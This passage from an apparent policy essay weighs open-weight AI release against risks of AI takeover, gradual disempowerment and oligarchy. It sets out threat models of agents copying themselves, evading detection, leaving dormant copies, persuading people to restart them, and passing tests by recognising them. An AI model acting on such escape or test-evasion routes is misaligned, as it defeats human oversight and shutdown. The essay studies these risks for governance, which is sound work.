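| Tse and colleagues, November 2026 | Misuse and accidents | Partly, through red lines for loss of control | No substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control worse |
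| European Commission's safety chapter, 2025 | Four risks that developers must always assess, plus others they identify | Loss of control is; gradual disempowerment isn't among the four | Precaution where scientific data are lacking |

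## What a case for open access has to show

None of these documents fully argues that publishing a strong AI model would leave humanity in control of its future. Someone making that argument could still use the idea of marginal risk, but most methods for measuring it were developed with attackers in mind, and several do not work when there is no attacker.

### Where a misuse analysis breaks down

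*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much AI adds to the risk of cyberattacks by multiplying four numbers: how many people carry out a given kind of attack, how often each tries per year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. It compares attackers who have AI with attackers who don't. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also bases its review of open models on the people who might use them to attack.

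Murray and colleagues want their method to cover loss of control as well, but a misaligned agent can do harm without anyone attempting an attack. The first two numbers would have to be replaced by the number of copies running and how often each has a chance to act on a bad aim. Nobody knows either of these numbers once the weights are public. A world without AI is also a poor baseline for a misaligned agent. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends measuring marginal risk mainly for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, and contrasts these with new dangers such as rogue AI.

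Gradual disempowerment fits even less well. Murray and colleagues don't claim their method works for diffuse risks that build up over time, such as labour market disruption. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that people can picture a nuclear war or a pandemic as an event, whereas an accumulative risk lies in a pattern. If an institution keeps relying on similar AI recommendations, a bias can become entrenched over many cases, even though a reviewer might find nothing wrong with any one of them.

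Small increases in risk also add up across developers. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on LessWrong, objects that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so each should account for a large part of the total risk. A reader replied with a counterexample in which three developers each pose an independent 80% risk. Removing any one of them would lower the total risk from 99.2% to 96%, so each could truthfully say that it added only about three percentage points. This example supports the post's complaint better than the reader's reply, because disaster is almost certain even though each developer's marginal risk is small.

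Finally, a developer can't use the release itself as a trial. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that other people can combine a downloaded model with other models or build it into an autonomous agent without the developer knowing. A case for open access therefore has to address both whether the released model is safe and whether anyone can control what people build with it.

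### The argument a proposer would need

A proposal for open access that took all this into account would have to do seven things:

1. Name the route to disempowerment that it answers.
2. State the baseline, including what closed developers will do anyway.
3. Show what the model can do on its own after its strongest plausible modification.
4. Show how the model behaves after ordinary fine-tuning.
5. Say who could respond to a failure, and how.
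6. Count the effects on later releases.
7. Name the result that would stop the release.

A proposer who can show that the model is too weak to act alone for long needs to say much less about its behaviour to answer the argument from power-seeking. That wouldn't answer the argument from gradual replacement, because a model that needs close supervision could still let one clerk do the work of ten without escaping anyone's control. The proposer might answer this second argument by showing that employers would adopt closed models almost as quickly, or that the release would leave people better able to reverse the change. A promise that open access will prevent monopoly doesn't answer either argument, since it concerns power concentration.

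### Choosing a baseline

GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists several baselines developers might use, such as human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, or the company's own previous model. The choice of baseline can determine the result. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. If they compare it with existing models, the baseline shifts as more dangerous models are released, which helped gpt-oss look safe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this shifting baseline to boiling a frog.

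Some companies have written such comparisons into their safety policies. GovAI reports that these companies may weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind's policy lets the company justify a deployment partly by how little risk it adds relative to competitors. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies also counted the models they expect from competitors, each might behave recklessly because it thought the others would. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is especially critical of developers who justify an open release by comparing it with their previous one, which it calls a "slippery slope".

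Still, someone arguing for open access should be allowed to point to closed developers. They will probably build strong AI whether or not anyone publishes weights, and Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* concedes that some of the most disturbing recent incidents involved closed models. Closed developers also use their best systems internally before outsiders see them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that governments know little about this internal use, which would give plotters secrecy and speed.

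The fairest solution is to ask proposers for two figures. The first is the risk that the release adds, given what closed developers are likely to do. The second is the total risk after the release, measured against a date that stays fixed when the next model comes out. If a proposer gives only the first figure, readers can't tell whether the release would add a little risk to a disaster that is already likely.

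### The model at its strongest

OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Someone proposing open release who is worried about disempowerment would similarly have to retrain the model to act as independently as possible. They would train a copy to work towards a goal for weeks, give it tools and long-term memory, and test whether it can earn money, rent computers, copy itself onto them and avoid detection. If the copy fails badly at all of these, even with expert help, it is unlikely to escape control for long.

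Tests of modified models are still rare. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release. They add that users can also merge two models, remove parts of one or edit its internal workings. A safeguard that survives one kind of modification can fail against another.

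The harder problem is that users can add abilities later, as they did with Llama 3. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat their tests whenever the training methods, the tools or the form of release changes materially, but once a model has been published, a bad result comes too late. A proposer should therefore leave a margin for later gains. If the model can already run unaided for two days and recent models have doubled that time every few months, the proposer should assume that better tools might soon lengthen it considerably.

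### Many ordinary users

If the model could survive on its own, the proposer has to argue that it wouldn't try, even after thousands of businesses have fine-tuned it. Testing copies before and after ordinary fine-tuning could provide evidence, but it would take a very large experiment. If 300 altered copies all behave well, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such copies would behave badly. With 10,000 users, that still allows for as many as 100 bad copies. To lower the limit to one bad copy in 10,000, the developer would need to test about 30,000 copies with no failures. Casper and colleagues say that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. At $30 each, 30,000 copies would cost $900,000 before testing, and a very large model would cost much more.

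Even that calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the sample resembles what users will do and that the tests detect every bad copy. A model that can distinguish tests from real use could pass 30,000 tests and still behave badly once released.

### Responding to a failure

Since tests can miss something, the proposer also has to say what would happen next. For an AI system that resists control, Gruetzemacher divides the increasingly drastic responses into three levels:

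| Level | What responders would do | What changes if the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Watch more closely, isolate particular machines, use other AI systems against it | Nobody has a list of the machines |
| 1 | Shut down parts of the network, deny it computing power, coordinate with other countries | Some copies may run on private hardware |
| 2 | Shut down power and production, and accept catastrophic side effects | Little, since everything stops |

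The last column, which isn't his, suggests that open release would mostly weaken the mildest responses, leaving governments to choose between doing too little and doing enormous damage.

Open weights cause the most trouble after an incident, when responders have to make sure the system is gone. Gruetzemacher warns that the system might leave dormant copies behind or talk someone into restarting it. Even if responders deleted every rogue copy, thousands of innocent users would still have the same weights, and if the flaw was in the weights, any of them could set it off again. A proposer should explain how these users would hear about a recall and why they would comply. It would help if the large data centres had agreed in advance to stop running a model on request, and if somebody had rehearsed this. Bengio and colleagues note that it is unclear who is accountable when someone modifies an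 open model.

Some preparations would help with open and closed models alike. Gruetzemacher thinks countries could install automatic cut-outs now with little political downside. He also recommends backup power and secure supplies of food and medicine, because leaders who know that people would survive a shutdown are more likely to order one. A proposer can count such measures only if they already exist.

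Gruetzemacher also proposes cut-outs for gradual disempowerment, but the plan is less convincing there. A cut-out works on a stock exchange because traders can resume an hour later. If AI had run a country's tax offices and food distribution for twenty years, switching it off would mainly hurt the people who had forgotten how to do without it. A better plan would keep enough people trained to do the essential jobs.

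### Later releases and a stopping point

Releasing a model's weights also affects later models. Competitors can build on the weights, and the next model may look harmless when compared with the one already released. Outside researchers might also use the released model to learn how to make later ones safer, which the proposer can fairly count as a benefit.

A risk budget would be one way to track cumulative risk. Suppose a society will accept one extra percentage point of risk from open models over ten years and expects twenty major releases. Each release could then add 0.05 points on average, and one that added 0.2 would use up the share of four releases. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically, but a developer can't control the total alone. Someone would have to track the total across all developers and refuse a release when the budget ran out.

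The proposer should also say, before testing begins, which result would stop the release. If no result would change the developer's mind, the tests have no bearing on the decision. The stopping result might be that any modified copy pays for its own computers for a week, or that more than one modified copy in 1,000 tries to avoid being shut down. Such commitments are uncommon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that companies typically describe the risk they will tolerate with words like "severe" or "acceptable", without saying what would count.

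### The same demands on restriction

People who want to keep a model closed also have to name the danger they want to reduce and show that their policy reduces it. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) points out that withholding a model delays only those who can't get something similar elsewhere. A state agency might steal the weights or use a foreign model, while a small hospital that wants to defend its computers can do neither. In Commey's starting example, well-resourced attackers need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders need about 1.43, so the restriction gives attackers a lead of about four and a half months.

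Commey then compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with removable safeguards does best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders followed by publication in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3%, and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages aren't probabilities. With a wider range of assumptions, permanent control does best in 32.3% of cases, almost as often as release with safeguards.

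The model concerns attackers and defenders, and the user has to supply a figure for the harm from an irreversible disaster. It therefore can't be used to determine whether openness makes disempowerment more likely, but its main question is still useful. A ban on open weights wouldn't delay a misaligned model inside a closed company. Anyone who favours restriction also has to answer Dickson's point that rules on open weights would need to be global. Commey observes that American chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. China's rules for domestic AI services give it no power over copies abroad. Theft could also defeat a restriction. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand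 the most capable attackers. Stolen weights would have most of the dangers of published ones, but outsiders wouldn't be able to examine them.

Anyone who wants to restrict access must also show that the policy won't create a worse concentration of power. Hendrycks and colleagues call the abuse of AI by a trusted minority "top-down" misuse. A rule that closes models to the public but lets their owners use them internally would make this misuse easier. Those proposing the restriction should state who may use the model, who can overrule those people, when the restriction ends, and what result would lift it, just as the publisher names a result that would stop the release.

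### Who has to prove what

In high-risk industries with mature safety rules, manufacturers usually have to show that their products are safe. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes the same requirement for developers of advanced AI. Such requirements can be very strict. Murray and colleagues mention that American regulators require failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly safely to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

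Aircraft engineers can test parts until they break, and they have decades of crash records, but nobody knows how to produce comparable figures for an AI system's aims. Requiring developers to prove safety with similar confidence would amount to a ban on advanced AI, because no capable model, open or closed, could pass. Anthropic has promised an "affirmative case" for the safety of its models, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no road map for producing one.

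The essay *Responsibility follows control* puts the burden of proof on those who want to block a release. They would need extraordinary evidence, and could block it only if safeguards in products and rules on use couldn't prevent a serious danger in time. This standard is reasonable for most models and most dangers. It works less well for disempowerment, because rules on use restrain people, and an agent with aims of its own may not follow them. Extraordinary evidence may also be impossible to get before a disaster that can happen only once.

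The essay accepts that irreversibility is the best argument for restricting open weights. How far this shifts the burden of proof depends on what people would learn by waiting. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a release would do 10 units of good and a 30% chance that it would do 20 units of harm. Releasing now is worth 1 unit on average (7 − 6). If a year of testing would reveal which it is, but the delay would reduce the benefit from 10 units to 8, waiting is worth 5.6 units (70% of 8). The developer should then wait, even though releasing now would do more good than harm on average. But if testing would reveal nothing, the developer would face the same odds a year later, with a smaller possible benefit.

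Restriction can be irreversible too. If a few companies or officials used the year to entrench themselves, everyone else might have no say in what happened when it ended. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues for suspicion of companies that cite uncertainty about safety when they withhold their best models, since they also have commercial reasons to withhold them.

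For models that can't act alone for long, it would be sensible to leave the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict release. For more capable agents, the publisher should have to show that release is acceptable, because publication can't be undone. If the restriction lasts beyond a fixed period, the burden should return to those who want to keep it, who would have to show what the extra time is for. Closed developers should answer the same questions about their own models before they use them, which is close to what Tech Policy Press recommends.

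### A worked comparison

Suppose someone has done all this and arrives at the following figures for the next twenty years. The numbers are invented. "AI takeover" means the disempowerment of humanity as a whole, and "oligarchy" means lasting rule by a few humans.

| | Without release | With release | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 2.0% | 2.6% | +0.6 |
| Oligarchy | 3.0% | 2.2% | −0.8 |
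| Either | 5.0% | 4.8% | −0.2 |

Release makes a terrible outcome less likely, but it raises the risk of human disempowerment by almost a third. Its advocates and critics therefore disagree about how bad an oligarchy would be compared with a takeover.

Suppose a takeover does 1 unit of harm and an oligarchy does *w*. The release adds 0.6 units of harm and removes 0.8 × *w*, so it does more good than harm only if *w* is greater than 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75. People should therefore favour this release if they think an oligarchy is more than three quarters as bad as a takeover, and oppose it if they think an oligarchy is less bad than that.

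Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, leans towards a value above 1. It argues that today's models are more patient, honest and selfless than people, and that a person who seized the world would probably be worse than average, perhaps even vengeful or sadistic. An AI system capable of takeover might also avoid some disastrous mistakes. But the note acknowledges that an AI takeover would itself be a sign that training had gone badly wrong. Future models may also learn mostly from finishing tasks and much less from being kind. In the note's LessWrong discussion, one participant recalled that several people had previously considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better on average.

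Some oligarchs would also lose control of their own AI systems. Suppose a quarter of oligarchies ended that way and the rest were half as bad as a takeover. The average oligarchy would then be 0.625 times as bad as a takeover (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5), which is still below the break-even point.

Small changes in the estimates change the result a lot. If the release raised the risk of takeover by 0.3 points instead of 0.6, *w* would have to exceed only 0.375. If it raised the risk by 0.9 points, oligarchy would have to be worse than takeover. Nobody can estimate either risk to within 0.3 of a percentage point, so a calculation like this can't settle whether to release a real model. Two people can still use it to find out whether they disagree about the probabilities or about *w*.

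### Staged, tiered and delayed release

A developer has options between publishing a model at once and never publishing it. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Tiered release sets stricter conditions for more capable models. Delayed release gives everyone the weights, but later. A policy can combine all three.

Staged release could supply some of the missing evidence about fine-tuning. The developer could let a few hundred businesses adapt a hosted model as they liked, then test the altered copies while it could still withdraw them. Casper and colleagues also discuss ways to hand over part of a model, such as running some of its layers on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's. Attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part of a small model, but it isn't known how hard this would be with a large one. The developer could also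 publish the model in encrypted form, so that only the developer can prepare inputs for it. This currently works for models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than leading ones.

The multi-tiered model mentioned earlier would allow open weights in its two lower tiers and forbid them in the highest. Özcan and colleagues suggest that some future weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. That would preserve more of the benefits of open weights than a ban, but every verified user would have a complete copy, and a single leak would make the weights public. The tiers also need to measure the relevant abilities, because tiers based on biological knowledge would rank a model too low if it knew little about viruses but was very good at acting alone.

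A longer delay before publishing a model's weights gives testers more time to find flaws. Commey records that OpenAI published the largest GPT-2 model 264 days after announcing it, while Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights after 11 days. Suppose testers need six months on average to find a hidden flaw, and have the same chance of finding it on each day it remains hidden. They would have a 76% chance of finding it within 264 days, but only a 6% chance within 11. These are upper limits, because some flaws appear only after users have modified the model.

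In the worked comparison, suppose a delay let testers remove half the added risk of takeover but gave up a quarter of the protection against oligarchy. The risk of takeover would be 2.3% and the risk of oligarchy 2.4%. Delayed release would be better than no release if *w* were above 0.5, and immediate release would be better than both only if *w* were above 1.5. People who give different weights to oligarchy might therefore agree on a delay. On the six-month assumption, finding half the flaws would take a little over four months, and competitors might have published similar models by then.

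### What tests can support now

Someone arguing for open access can name a route, a baseline and a stopping point without new science, but the other four steps depend on evidence that is only partly available.

| What the proposer has to show | What they could do now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What the modified model can do alone | Retrain copies and give them long tasks | Agreed tests, and a way to allow for later improvements |
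| How it behaves after ordinary fine-tuning | Compare a few hundred altered copies | A realistic sample of users, and tests that a model can't recognise |
| Who could respond to a failure | Rehearse a recall with large data centres | Knowledge of where the other copies are |
| The effect on later releases | Compare the model with a fixed baseline | Someone to keep a total for all developers |

Results in the first row are the most useful today, although they can change with small differences in how the testers train the model. They may be enough to rule out a power-seeking disaster from a model that loses track of its task after a few hours. For an agent that could survive on its own, the proposer would also need the evidence in the second and third rows, which nobody can yet supply. A developer of such an agent could defend staged access, but to defend full publication they would have to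 guess how bad an oligarchy would be.
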